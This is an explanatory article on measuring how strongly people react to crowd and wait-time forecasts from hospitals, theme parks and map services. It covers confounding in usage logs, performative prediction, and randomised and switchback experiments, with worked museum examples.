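# Measuring how strongly users respond to crowd and wait-time forecasts

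## What a crowd forecast changes, and what is to be measured

Crowd and wait-time displays are websites, apps and signs that show the public how busy a place is, has been or will be. Hospitals run them for emergency departments, theme parks for rides, and map services for shops and roads. Some people who look change their plans, so the crowd that turns up differs from the one that would have come if nobody had looked. Measuring the response to a display means working out the size of that difference. The problem belongs partly to operations research and health economics, which deal with queues and patients' choices, and partly to the theory of prediction, where economists have argued since the 1920s about forecasts that change what they predict.

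Hamilton, a city in Ontario, launched a typical display in December 2019. Hamilton Health Sciences' *Hamilton hospitals now posting emergency wait times online* describes a website that shows the average wait to see a doctor or nurse practitioner at each of the city's emergency departments and urgent care centres. The average covers the previous six hours and is updated every 15 minutes. At the launch, Greg Rutledge, chief of emergency medicine at one of the hospitals, stressed that patients should not use the figures to choose where to go. A later Hamilton Health Sciences article, *Study shows benefits of Hamilton’s emergency wait times website*, instead recommends the site to patients looking for the shortest wait in the city, unless they are severely ill. It cites a 2021 study in which arrivals fell by about 10 percent in the hour after a 60-minute rise in the average wait.

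### Kinds of display

A six-hour average lags behind the current wait. Suppose that the wait at a hospital jumps at noon from one hour to three, and that patients arrive at a steady rate. At two o'clock, four of the six hours in the window are from before the jump, so the website shows 1 hour 40 minutes. It does not show three hours until six in the evening. A shorter window catches up sooner. Central Adelaide Local Health Network's *Emergency department status* averages over two hours and adds a label (normal, busy or very busy). The figure is older still by the time the user has driven to the hospital. The information delay is the total time between the state that a display describes and the user's arrival.

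A live reading removes most of the delay on the display's side. *Wait Times*, from Brant Community Healthcare System, another Ontario hospital group, includes a count of the patients waiting to see a physician. Google Maps adds a live reading to a typical pattern, which it calls "popular times". Google's *About popular times, wait times & visit duration data* defines this as average popularity over the last few months, hour by hour, relative to the busiest hour of the week. *Behind the scenes* (D'Zmura, 2020) gives an example in which the two differ. An ice cream shop that is usually quiet on Tuesdays gives away sundaes one Tuesday and gets more than twice its usual number of customers. The live reading shows the queue, but the typical pattern still shows a quiet afternoon.

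Forecasts try to predict the conditions users will actually meet. Strobel (2023) explains in *Waiting for Dr. Godot* that a machine-learning model in the Niagara region of Ontario uses hospitals' electronic records to update its wait-time predictions for five sites every six minutes. The public sees these predictions in 30-minute blocks. The model predicts the 90th-percentile wait, which nine patients in ten should not exceed, so most people who trust the number will get in sooner. Walt Disney World ran a similar system for its rides when it offered FASTPASS, a ticket that let guests come back later and skip the regular line. *Enhancing the Guest Experience*, by Buczkowski and Chu, describes how staff reran models of how many ticket holders would return every five to ten minutes, and posted the projected waits at the entrances and in an app.

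A single hospital can have several of these numbers at the same time. ERstat's *Juravinski Hospital*, a page on an independent website, showed three for a Hamilton emergency department late one Saturday night: the hospital's own posted wait of 4 hours 38 minutes, an average of 3 hours 17 minutes for Saturday nights over the previous eight weeks, and an estimate of 4 hours 35 minutes for someone leaving home then. A reader who saw only the eight-week average would have expected a wait over an hour shorter than a reader who saw either of the others. All such numbers, including live readings and averages, count here as the displayed forecast, F, because users treat them as a guide to what is coming.

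### What people do with the number

Someone who sees a high crowd or wait-time figure can go elsewhere, go at another time, give up the visit, or go anyway. Hospitals focus on patients going elsewhere or giving up the visit. In *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, Park, Ouyang and colleagues expect displays to keep some mild cases away from crowded departments and to move other patients to less crowded ones. Disney used its posted waits to invite guests to come back later in the day. ERstat's *Hamilton General Hospital* page similarly lists the best times to visit for emergency care. Average waits are shortest on Mondays at 6 p.m., at about an hour and a half, and longest on Thursdays at 10 a.m., at about four hours.

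A counter at the door cannot distinguish these responses, because it records one fewer arrival whether the person went across town, came on Monday instead or stayed home. Visits that move to another site or time are called displacement, and whether a fall in arrivals reduces crowding overall depends on how much of it is displacement.

People who go anyway fall into two groups. Some had no choice that the display could influence. In the Hong Kong data for 2019, ambulances brought in 87.6% of the most critical patients, and crews there take such patients to the nearest hospital. Others check the display and still go, but prepare for the wait, for example by packing a book. Rutledge had them in mind when he spoke of comfort in a stressful time. A display may be worth having for their sake alone, but its effect on them doesn't show up in arrival data. *Hamilton hospitals posting wait times for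 emergency care*, from St. Joseph's Healthcare Hamilton, also mentions screens in waiting rooms. These don't affect arrivals either for most people who see them, since they have already come.

Low forecasts matter too, because they attract people. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence their own targets, gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which drivers avoid a predicted jam and the jam fails to form. Both are self-defeating forecasts, which become wrong because people act on them. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "suicidal prophecy" in 1936, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes it as the mirror image of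 the self-fulfilling kind.

A crowd may attract people rather than deter them. Biggs also cites an experiment in which listeners were more likely to download a song if they believed that other users liked it, and a full bar may attract passers-by in the same way. A longer wait is unlikely to draw people to an emergency department or a road, but for a restaurant or a festival the direction of the response needs to be measured.

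### The causal question

A forecast can be wrong without being self-defeating. If a park displays a forecast of 1,000 visitors and 940 come, the display may have kept people away, or rain may have. Biggs's test for self-fulfilling prophecies, which also applies here, is whether the outcome would change if only the belief changed. For a crowd display, the question is how many people would have arrived at the same site in the same hour if the display had shown another number, or none. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) applies the vocabulary of causal inference to machine learning. In that vocabulary, putting a predictive model into use is an intervention, like giving a drug.

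The effect of a forecast can be measured against showing no number or against showing a different one. An operator deciding whether to run a display needs the first comparison. An operator who already has a display and wants to know how adding half an hour to the displayed wait changes arrivals needs the second. The arithmetic below shows how much the two answers can differ.

A forecast's effect also depends on whether anyone sees it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which do. They take this distinction from a 1954 paper by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Disney used its attendance forecasts internally to set park hours and plan staffing, so they were close to private, while the wait times posted at the rides were public.

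### A worked example

Take a museum on one particular Saturday. Four quantities describe what a display does to its attendance.

Baseline demand, D0, is the number of visitors who would come if the museum displayed no forecast, here 1,000. The adoption share, s, is the fraction of prospective visitors whose choice the display can influence, here 0.2. It excludes people who never look at the display and people who would come whatever it showed. Per-user sensitivity, b, is the fall in arrivals for each visitor added to the displayed forecast if everybody used the tool, here 1.5. The aggregate response, k, is the corresponding fall at the actual adoption share, so k = s × b = 0.3.

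One more number is necessary, because people do not start from ignorance. Let R be the level that users expect when they have no display to look at, and set it at 800. This Saturday is going to be busier than they think. Arrivals, D, are then

D = D0 − k(F − R)

If the museum displays a forecast of 1,000, the number who would have come without a display, the forecast is 200 above what users expected. Arrivals fall by 0.3 × 200 = 60, to 940. Of the 1,000 prospective visitors, 200 use the display, and the forecast lowers each one's chance of coming by 30 percentage points, so 60 of them do something else. The other 800 still come.

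| Displayed forecast (F) | Arrivals (D) | Arrivals minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,000 | – |
| 600 | 1,060 | +460 |
| 800 | 1,000 | +200 |
| 1,000 | 940 | −60 |
| 1,200 | 880 | −320 |

Displaying 800 has the same effect as displaying nothing, because users already expected 800. Displaying 1,000 reduces attendance by 60 compared with displaying nothing and by 120 compared with displaying 600. Both comparisons give k = 0.3 (60 visitors over a gap of 200, and 120 over a gap of 400), but the first requires knowing R, the attendance users already expected, which turnstiles don't record. The second doesn't require R because it compares two displayed numbers. The museum can't correct its forecast by displaying 940 the next time the same conditions arise, because 958 people would then come. Whether there is a self-consistent forecast, one that comes true after people have reacted to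 it, is a separate problem.

Splitting k into two factors follows Park and colleagues, who estimate the share of patients sensitive to the announced wait separately from how strongly those patients react. In the published version of *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements*, their estimate of the share is 3.1%, far below the museum's 20%. With that share and an unchanged b, displaying 1,000 would turn away about nine people instead of 60, which nobody would notice on most days. Rodemann and colleagues instead use the "performative response rate", which is the fraction of drivers in a test group who changed route because of the predictions. Among the museum's users it would be 30% (60 of 200), but only 15% if the museum displayed 900. The rate therefore describes the response to one message, whereas k describes how the response grows with the number displayed.

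The 60 missing visitors are an effect on one site. For a single user, the effect is a 30-point lower chance of going to this museum on this Saturday. For the city, the drop in visits could be almost any number up to 60. If 40 of the 60 go to a gallery across the river, the two places lose only 20 visits between them, and a queue forms at the gallery. If the gallery has its own display, the 40 extra people will raise the number shown and put off some of that display's users. Park and colleagues say this link separates emergency departments, where an announcement at one hospital affects its neighbours, from call centres, where most earlier research on announced delays took place. It is a form of interference, in which one person's exposure to a display changes the outcome for somebody else.

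The straight line is a simplification and can give impossible results. If everybody used the display, k would be 1.5, and a displayed forecast of 1,500 would bring minus 50 visitors, so real responses must flatten out somewhere. They may also come in steps. At Niagara, the public sees "30 minutes" whether the model predicts 35 minutes or 50, and can hardly respond to the difference. The adoption share may also change with the crowd, if people check the display mainly on days when they expect trouble. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the relation more generally, as a function of any shape from the published prediction to the outcome it causes. The line is best read as an approximation to that function over the range of forecasts a site usually displays.

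The units of k depend on what the display shows. The museum displays visitors, while most hospitals display minutes, in which case k is the fall in arrivals per extra displayed minute. Hospitals also report different statistics. Hamilton posts an average wait, Niagara the 90th percentile and Hong Kong the 95th, so the same waiting room would show a much longer wait on Hong Kong's website than on Hamilton's. An estimate of k from one display can't be applied to another without conversion.

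### Why the size of k matters

For an operator, k determines how much a display can relieve crowding. Suppose the museum becomes unpleasant above 950 visitors. With k at 0.3, displaying 1,000 keeps attendance below that level. With k at 0.1, 980 people come, and the museum needs timed tickets or another door. An operator may also be tempted to display a false number. To bring attendance down to 900 with k at 0.3, the museum would have to display about 1,133, which it knows is too high. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering" for changing outcomes rather than learning to predict them, and they connect it with the power that platforms have over their users. A larger k is also not always better. *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times* found evidence that posted waits can spread patients better and shorten queues. But in some of its simulations,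 when patients were sensitive to delay, displays based on historical averages made the load swing between hospitals and lengthened the average wait.

A forecaster needs k to interpret errors. The museum's forecast of 1,000 was a perfect estimate of baseline demand, but it missed actual attendance by 60. Anyone who scores forecasts against turnstile counts will rate it lower for that, and may prefer a model that underestimated baseline demand and happened to predict 940. A forecaster also needs k to predict from a trial how a full release will perform. Rodemann and colleagues imagine a company that tests a new routing model on selected users in San Francisco and wants to know how wrong it could be once drivers across the Bay Area can see it. Those drivers will react too, and the error measured in the trial already includes the first group's reactions.

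Visitors have the most personal stake. A user who sees a forecast of 1,000 and goes anyway finds 940 people, slightly fewer than forecast. One who stayed at home might have gone if she had known how many others would stay at home too. In a hospital network the mistake can be serious. The Hong Kong study warns that patients who consult the display can be "unfairly" punished for their initiative when many others do the same and the information is late, since the short wait they travelled for may be gone when they arrive. Some people should not respond to the forecast at all. *Availability of Emergency Department Wait Times Information* reports critics' worry that seriously ill patients will see a long wait and stay away, along with the reply that patients judge the severity of their own illness reasonably well. A single k for all patients cannot settle that dispute, because it does not show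 whether those who stayed away all had minor injuries such as sprained ankles or included someone having a heart attack.

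## Why ordinary usage records give the wrong answer

An operator who has run a display for a year usually has a log of the number displayed in each time slot and the number of people who came. Attendance is usually higher when the display shows a higher number, so comparing the two doesn't reveal whether high forecasts kept some people away. A museum fills up on wet Saturdays in the school holidays, and a decent forecasting model predicts that it will, so high forecasts coincide with large crowds. Rain and holidays are confounders because they affect both the forecast and attendance, which creates a correlation between the two even if nobody reacts to the forecast.

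### A slope with the wrong sign

Return to the museum, with k at 0.3. Its forecast now always equals baseline demand, and users would otherwise expect 800 visitors on every Saturday. Replacing D0 with F in the equation for arrivals gives

D = F − k(F − R) = (1 − k)F + kR = 0.7F + 240

| Baseline demand (D0) | Displayed forecast (F) | Arrivals (D) | Effect of the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 520 | +120 |
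| 600 | 600 | 660 | +60 |
| 800 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 940 | −60 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,080 | −120 |

A regression of arrivals on forecasts gives a slope of +0.7, but the causal effect is −0.3. Adding 100 to the displayed forecast reduces arrivals by 30, whereas treating the slope as causal would predict an increase of 70.

The two numbers differ by exactly 1 because baseline demand rises by one visitor for every visitor added to the forecast. In general, the slope is λ − k, where λ is the average rise in baseline demand that accompanies each extra visitor in the displayed forecast. λ is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a random number, so the log becomes more misleading as the forecasting model improves.

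Subtracting the slope from 1 gives the right k here (1 − 0.7 = 0.3), but an analyst can rely on this only if they know that λ is 1. If baseline demand has a standard deviation of 200 from one Saturday to the next, and the forecast misses it by random errors with a standard deviation of about 130, λ is 0.7 and the slope is +0.7 even if nobody reacts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions methods that bound an effect when the data cannot determine its exact size. Here, an analyst who assumes only that λ lies between 0 and 1 can conclude that k lies between −0.7 and 0.3, so the museum would not learn whether its display deters people or attracts them.

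The same reversal appears in real data. Sivey (2016), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, related the average wait in each three-hour period at 38 emergency departments in Victoria, Australia, to the number of low-urgency patients who arrived in that period and stayed for treatment. Without controls, each extra minute of waiting was associated with 0.009 more patients. Comparing each hospital only with itself brought the figure close to zero, and further controls took it to −0.003. It reached −0.033 only when he isolated the increases in waiting that occurred because a patient in immediate danger arrived and drew doctors and nurses away. Such an emergency in the *following* period did not predict the current wait, which supports his view that the emergencies caused the delays.

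Victoria had no public real-time display in those years, and the −0.033 mostly reflects patients who walked out after arriving, so it does not estimate k. But it is about ten times the estimate that ordinary controls gave, so an analyst who used only those controls would have concluded that waits hardly matter.

### Why controls run out

Analysts usually address confounding by comparing similar days, such as Saturdays with the same weather, the same place in the calendar and the same attendance the week before. That doesn't work here because the museum's model computes its forecast from exactly these inputs. Saturdays that match on all of them get the same forecast, so comparing them can't show how visitors respond to a different one. When two Saturdays do have different forecasts, at least one input differed, and that difference may have changed attendance regardless of the forecast.

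Ordinary usage records lack overlap, which *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines as the requirement that every action has a positive probability under every combination of confounders that can occur. For a display, each number would need some chance of appearing in each set of conditions, but a deterministic model always shows the same number under the same conditions.

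Even ten more years of records under the same forecasts wouldn't show how strongly visitors respond to the display. A second analyst could believe that nobody looks at the museum's display and that baseline demand varies less than the forecasts do, from 520 on the quietest Saturday in the table to 1,080 on the busiest. Her account would fit every row as well as the true one, because their predictions differ only for numbers that the museum has never displayed in those conditions. If the museum displayed 600 on a Saturday when the model forecasts 1,000, she would expect 940 visitors, while the true figure would be 1,060.

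Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove this in general in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. They want to know the expected outcome under conditions x if someone set the prediction to a chosen value, regardless of the model's own output. When the prediction is a deterministic function of x, no amount of data can determine that expected outcome without more knowledge of the shapes of the relationships between the conditions, the prediction and the outcome.

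They also simulated the obvious fix of recording the prediction and giving it to a second model as an extra input. With 200,000 records and a deterministic linear forecaster, the second model attributed everything to the prediction, including the direct effect of the conditions. When they switched to a new forecaster, the second model made larger errors than a model trained without the predictions. The museum would make the same mistake if it fitted D = 0.7F + 240 and concluded that displaying a forecast of 600 on the busy Saturday would bring 660 people.

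Replacing the regression with a more powerful model doesn't solve the problem either. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) examines large pretrained forecasting models that accept outside variables as inputs. It shows that when an analyst changes an input to an ideal predictor trained on observational data, the output changes by the causal effect plus a confounding term. For the museum, the sum is −0.3 + 1 = 0.7. The confounding term is guaranteed to be zero only if the other variables in the model block every non-causal path between the input and the outcome.

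### When the records do contain the answer

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang then describe three situations in which the effect can still be recovered. In all three, the forecast changes in some way that the direct effect of the conditions cannot reproduce.

The simplest way to measure the response is to use randomness in the forecast. If the museum's software adds a random error to each displayed forecast, Saturdays with identical conditions get different numbers, and the differences in attendance show how visitors respond. The error must be unrelated to anything else that affects attendance. This method also only covers forecasts that had a chance of appearing. Errors of up to 50 visitors don't directly show how people would respond to a forecast that is 300 too low. Operators can randomise forecasts for this purpose, but randomness can also arise in other ways. Software may add noise to protect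 privacy, or a faulty rain gauge may give the model a wrong reading while visitors respond to the actual rain. To use the gauge's errors, the analyst needs to know what pattern they follow.

The forecast can also be more complicated than the demand it predicts, which the authors call overparameterisation. Suppose baseline demand rises in a straight line, from 600 on a dry Saturday to 800 with three hours of rain and 1,000 with six. The model has learned a curve and forecasts 600, 800 and 1,100. Arrivals are then 660, 800 and 910. An analyst who knows that demand follows a straight line can extend the line through the first two arrival figures to 940 for the wettest day, and the line through the first two forecasts to 1,000. On that day the forecast was 100 above its line and arrivals were 30 below theirs, so k is 30/100, or 0.3.

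That conclusion depends on the relationship being a straight line. If demand levels off in heavy rain because people would rather stay at home, the display did not cause the shortfall of 30 visitors. The proof assumes that the analyst has the right family of shapes for the direct effect of the conditions, that the forecasting model falls outside that family, and that the forecast's effect is linear and adds to that direct effect. For crowds, this is probably the least dependable of the three situations. Operators use complicated models because they think demand is complicated, and they cannot observe baseline demand while the display is running.

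Discrete outputs are more promising. Many displays show a label or a rounded number, so the message jumps while conditions change smoothly. If the museum's screen can show only 800 or 1,000, and switches when the model's internal figure passes 900, then a Saturday at 899 and a Saturday at 901 are almost identical except for the screen. Arrivals are 899 on the first and 841 on the second, a difference of 58. Baseline demand was two visitors higher on the second, so raising the displayed number by 200 reduced arrivals by 60, and k is again 0.3.

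This comparison requires everything else that affects attendance to change smoothly at the threshold. If the museum also starts charging a peak price at 900, the comparison can't separate the effect of the price from the effect of the display. The result also applies only to days near 900, unless the display has the same effect in all conditions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang make that assumption to generalize beyond the threshold, and warn against extrapolating far without it.

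In their simulations, the results for all three situations matched the proofs. A model with the recorded prediction among its inputs did about as well under a new forecaster as a model trained on that forecaster's own data. But the researchers built the data from census records on income and programmed the response to predictions themselves, so the simulations test the mathematics, not human behaviour. The proofs also assume no interference, meaning that a prediction for one unit does not affect the outcome for another, and crowds often break this assumption. Treating a whole hour at the museum as the unit, instead of a single visitor, deals with interference between people who share that hour's queue, but not with a high forecast for two o'clock that sends people to the museum at four.

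### Keeping the number that people saw

All three routes require a record of the displayed forecast, which operators may not keep. Analysts can't determine even the sign of the effect from conditions and attendance alone. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example with an unrecorded treatment. In one world the treatment averages +1 and each unit raises the outcome by 1, while in the other it averages −1 and each unit lowers the outcome by 1. Both worlds produce identical data on starting conditions and outcomes, and a predictor that is perfectly calibrated in one is perfectly calibrated in the other. At the museum, attendance 30 below baseline could equally mean that the display showed 100 more than people expected and put them off, or that it showed 100 fewer and disappointed people who like a crowd.

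The omission also reduces accuracy. If the museum fits a model to conditions and attendance alone, the model's predictions will include visitors' reactions to whatever forecasts were on display at the time. If the museum then installs a new forecaster whose forecasts differ from the old ones by 100, the fitted model will be wrong by 0.3 × 100 = 30 visitors, on top of its other errors. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang show more generally that this extra loss grows with the square of both the strength of the response and the distance between the two sets of forecasts. A model retrained on such records will still include the old reactions.

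Records should include the number that appeared on the screen, after any rounding, and when it appeared. Rerunning the model later may give a different number, because the software or its input data may have changed. Strobel had to piece together his record of Niagara's predictions from the software company's files for some months and figures scraped from the public website for others.

### Comparing users with everyone else

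An app's log can also be used to compare people who opened it with people who didn't, but this comparison is misleading because people open a crowd app when they are already thinking of going. Suppose 100,000 adults live near the museum and 500 of them open the app on the Saturday when it displays 1,000. Without the display, 200 of the 500 would have come, but only 140 do, so the display cuts their visiting rate from 40% to 28%. Among the other 99,500 adults, 800 come, a rate of 0.8%. Someone comparing the 28% with the 0.8% would wrongly conclude that the app greatly increases visits.

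Comparing users only with other people who had planned a visit would be fairer, but the groups would still differ. In an earlier version of their Hong Kong study, Park and colleagues estimated that 4.8% of patients categorised as non-urgent were sensitive to the announced wait, against 0.8% of those categorised as urgent. Patients over 60 were much less likely to be sensitive than younger ones. People with mild complaints are more likely to use the display, and they can also more easily put off a visit for other reasons. Part of the difference in behaviour between users and non-users therefore comes from differences in age and health.

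### When arrivals change the display

Live displays add reverse causation, because arrivals affect the displayed wait as well as responding to it. Hong Kong computes its announced wait from patients of the previous three hours, so people who arrive at noon help to determine what the website shows at one. *The interdependence between hospital choice and waiting time* (van de Klundert, Cominetti and colleagues, 2023) applies the standard queueing formula to Shanghai. Under that formula, if a doctor can see 12 patients an hour, the average wait is 15 minutes when nine arrive per hour and 55 minutes when eleven do. A regression of arrivals on waits will pick up this effect as a positive relationship.

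Van de Klundert and colleagues study policies that improve primary care to draw patients away from Shanghai's large hospitals. When patients leave, waits at those hospitals fall and some patients return. A model that treats the wait as a fixed attribute of a hospital leaves out these returns and overestimates the policy's effect, so the researchers solve for waits and patients' choices together.

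Comparing the display at noon with arrivals at one o'clock puts events in the right order but doesn't remove the problem. Whatever filled the waiting room at noon, such as a flu outbreak, is probably still bringing people in an hour later. A slow display, such as a six-hour average, can create the opposite illusion because it peaks well after the queue does, often when arrivals are already falling for the night. High displayed waits then come before quiet hours, so the display appears to deter people, even though arrivals would fall at that time with the screen switched off.

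That slowness is useful, though. Cheng and colleagues model digital platforms that react to their users by a fixed rule, and show that chance events can still reveal the effect of the platform's actions. In an emergency department, this would mean comparing two Tuesdays with equally long queues at three o'clock, on one of which a minibus accident had filled the waiting room at eleven. The six-hour average is higher on that day although the queue is the same, so any difference in later arrivals is due to the display. One shock is generally not enough, because it moves the queue and the display together, so their proof uses shocks at two successive steps. The proof also assumes that earlier events matter only through the present queue and the present display. A minibus accident probably satisfies this assumption, but a flu outbreak does not, because patients with flu keep arriving after three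 o'clock whatever the screen shows.

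## Randomised experiments when users share the same queue

Operators can't use old records to measure how strongly visitors respond to a crowd forecast, because the conditions that fill the museum also determine the number on its screen. An operator can break that link by randomising who sees the display, when it is on, or which number it shows. Drug trials use the same method, but their patients rarely affect each other. Museum visitors who see the forecast stand in the same queue as those who don't, and someone who stays away on Saturday may add to the crowd on Sunday.

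### Showing the display to random users

The simplest experiment runs inside an app. When a user opens the page for Saturday, the software randomly shows her either the forecast or a blank space, with equal probability, and records which one she saw. The museum then compares how many people from each group came.

Suppose that 100 of the museum's 200 users see a forecast of 1,000 and the other 100 see no forecast. All 100 users without the forecast come, but only 70 of those who see it do. Seeing the forecast therefore lowers a user's chance of coming by 30 percentage points, given what everybody else is seeing. A full launch would not necessarily remove 60 visitors (30% of 200), because the effect may change when all 200 users see the forecast.

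The multiplication is valid only if nobody reacts to the queue itself. Waiting times show the problem most clearly. Suppose the wait at the entrance is 40 minutes with 1,000 visitors and falls by a minute for every ten fewer visitors. The 30 people who stayed away cut the wait to 37 minutes for both groups. An analyst who compares the groups' waits finds no difference and may conclude that the display doesn't shorten queues, even though a full launch would save everybody six minutes.

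The error is harder to see for arrivals. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) models a queue that people can join or walk past after seeing its length and the price of entry. It divides the effect of a price change into a direct effect, on people's willingness to join a queue of a given length, and an indirect effect, which arises because the price change also alters the usual queue length. A plain comparison of users captures only the direct effect.

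In a simple model, a small ticket desk can serve 60 people an hour on average. One willing visitor comes by per minute on average, and nobody joins if two people are already there. The desk has nobody, one person or two people for a third of the time each, so 40 visitors an hour join. If a message makes people 10% less likely to join, comparing those who saw it with those who didn't suggests a loss of four visitors an hour. But the true loss is about two, because the desk is full less often and some people who would have walked past join instead.

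Li and colleagues give a formula that recovers the full effect of a small change from an experiment on individual users. Let c be the number of people the desk can serve per hour, p<sub>k</sub> the share of time with k people at the desk, and g<sub>k</sub> the proportional change in joining when k people are there. Then

change in arrivals = c × p<sub>0</sub> × Σ<sub>k</sub> g<sub>k</sub> × (p<sub>k+1</sub> + p<sub>k+2</sub> + …)

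For the ticket desk, this is 60 × 1/3 × (−0.1 × 2/3 − 0.1 × 1/3) = −2. Each g<sub>k</sub> comes from the experiment, using users who met a queue of the same length, and the other terms come from observing the queue.

The formula assumes a single queue with random service times, where people decide on the spot whether to join. Museum users decide at home, from a number that may be hours old, so applying the formula would first require a model of that delay. The same paper has a simpler result that needs fewer assumptions. Over a long period, the number of people who join equals the number the desk serves, which depends only on how much of the time the desk is busy. If the desk is always busy, with or without the display, the display cannot change total admissions, however large the difference between the two groups of users.

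Engineers face the same problem when they test software on a congested internet connection, because a program that sends less data leaves more bandwidth for other programs. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) recommends treating ordinary user-by-user tests in this setting with scepticism, and either switching whole networks between versions or measuring during a gradual release.

### Being offered the tool and using it

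Operators can rarely make people look at a forecast, but they can randomise an offer to see it, such as an email with a link. Some recipients will ignore the email, and some people who weren't sent it will find the page anyway. Comparing everyone who was sent the email with everyone who wasn't gives the effect of the offer. Grouping people by whether they opened the page would bring back the self-selection that biases estimates from ordinary logs.

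Suppose that the museum tries this before its public launch, with 400 members who all intend to come on Saturday. It emails a random 200 of them. In the emailed group 100 members open the forecast, and in the other group 20 do. Opening it lowers a member's chance of coming by 30 percentage points, so 170 of the emailed group come, against 194 of the rest. The offer has reduced visits by 12 percentage points (24 out of 200) and raised use by 40 points, from 10% to 50%. The effect of use is the ratio of the two:

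effect of use = (effect of the offer on visits) / (effect of the offer on use) = −12/40 = −0.3

Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, and the email is the instrument. It recovers the 30-point effect without comparing willing users with unwilling ones. An operator deciding whether to send the emails needs the 12-point effect, because some members will ignore real emails too. The 30-point effect is more useful for predicting what happens when a different share of visitors looks at the display.

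The ratio is correct only if the email affects attendance through the forecast alone. An email also reminds people about the museum, so the other group should get the same message without the link. The email also must not discourage anyone from opening a forecast they would otherwise have opened. Even then, the 30 points apply only to people who looked because of the email. Enthusiasts who find the page by themselves may react more strongly.

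Interference is a problem here too, because the 36 members who stayed away shortened the queue for both groups. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) cites a "peer encouragement" design by Kang and Imbens, which allows for people ignoring the offer when the share of people who receive it varies between groups.

### Switching the display on and off

In a switchback experiment, everyone gets the same treatment at the same time, and the treatment changes between time slots. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the design to studies from 1938 and 1941 in which researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows. Ride-hailing companies now use it to test prices on whole cities.

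The museum would toss a coin for each day to decide whether the display is on or off for all users. Average attendance on "on" days minus average attendance on "off" days gives an estimate of the display's effect that includes people's reactions to the queue. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) defines the target as the average difference between always giving the treatment and never giving it, which is what an operator considering a launch wants to know.

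*Cultural institutions* (2022), a registration for an experiment at the Van Gogh Museum in Amsterdam, describes a planned trial of this kind, though it tests a multimedia guide rather than a crowd display. Three versions of the guide rotate by day over three weeks. The researchers decided against assigning versions to individual visitors because people in the building at the same time influence each other. They balanced the schedule across days of the week but did not randomise it, so their conclusions depend more on the three sets of days being alike in other respects.

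For a crowd display, an average over all days can hide a strong response. A switchback over the five Saturdays in the earlier table would show an average effect of zero, because the quiet forecasts attract as many people as the busy ones put off. To measure the response, the museum would have to analyse busy and quiet days separately, or switch between two displayed numbers.

#### Carry-over

Postponed visits are a harder problem. The Van Gogh registration argues that one day's treatment cannot affect the next, because nearly all visitors come only once during the study. That is reasonable for a guide that people get after they arrive, but not for a crowd forecast, which can lead someone to move their only visit to another day.

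Suppose baseline demand is 1,000 people a day, the display deters 60 people each day it is on, and 20 of them come the next day instead, whatever the display shows then.

| Display yesterday | Display today | Arrivals today |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1,000 |
| on | off | 1,020 |
| off | on | 940 |
| on | on | 960 |

A permanent display would reduce attendance by 40 a day, from 1,000 to 960. If the museum strictly alternates days with the display on and off, average attendance is 940 on days with it and 1,020 on days without it, a difference of 80, which is twice the true effect. If it tosses a coin each day instead, the averages are 950 and 1,010, and the difference of 60 is still too large. The museum gets the right answer only by comparing days that follow a day with the same setting.

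Statisticians therefore use longer blocks and discard the start of each one, called the burn-in period. Hu and Wager calculate how much this helps when carry-over fades steadily but never quite disappears. Halving the error of a standard switchback then takes eight times as many days. Without carry-over it would take four times as many, and a switchback with a well-chosen burn-in comes close to that rate.

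Switchback experiments don't measure effects that accumulate or persist. A crowd display might have such effects, because users who find the forecast accurate may trust it more and check it every week. Switching the display on or off for a few days gives new users too little time to learn whether it is accurate, and experienced users too little time to forget. A switchback therefore measures the response of users who have as much experience with the display as those in the trial.

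The effect of postponed visits may not fade steadily either. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) models carry-over as a curve showing how much each past moment affects the present, and lists constant influence and linear decline as common choices. If families who skip one Saturday wait for the next, the museum's curve would have a second peak at seven days, and dropping only Sundays would not account for it.

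The museum can test how long carry-over lasts. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, start from the shortest plausible duration and check whether assignments older than that still affect attendance. If so, they try longer durations and stop at the first one the test does not reject. This gives only a lower bound on how long carry-over lasts, because a small experiment may fail to detect postponements that last for weeks.

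They also test for anticipation, which occurs when future treatments affect present behaviour. Bojinov and colleagues consider this impossible for a ride-hailing passenger who doesn't know the next hour's price, but crowd forecasts tell people about the future. If the museum forecasts a busy Sunday on Saturday morning, some people will come on Saturday instead, so Sunday's treatment will change Saturday's attendance. Liu and Zhong's test compares schedules that agree up to some date and differ afterwards, using only attendance from before they diverge.

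#### Choosing the slots

Carry-over affects short slots most, but longer slots leave more time for demand to change for other reasons. Li and colleagues give the extreme example of switching once a year, when almost anything could explain the difference. In their simulation of four weeks in an emergency department, which used half-hourly arrival rates from 2004 records, standard switchbacks did relatively well with one-day slots because arrivals varied more within days than between them.

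The number of slots matters more than the number of visitors. Liu and Zhong describe a trial with 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks, which provides only 20 independent assignments. Their method keeps stretches of time that were entirely on or entirely off, and calculates how often randomly reassigning them would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Four such stretches assigned by a fair coin have only 16 possible reassignments, so even the most extreme result has a one-in-16 chance of arising by luck, and no finding can be significant at the 5% level.

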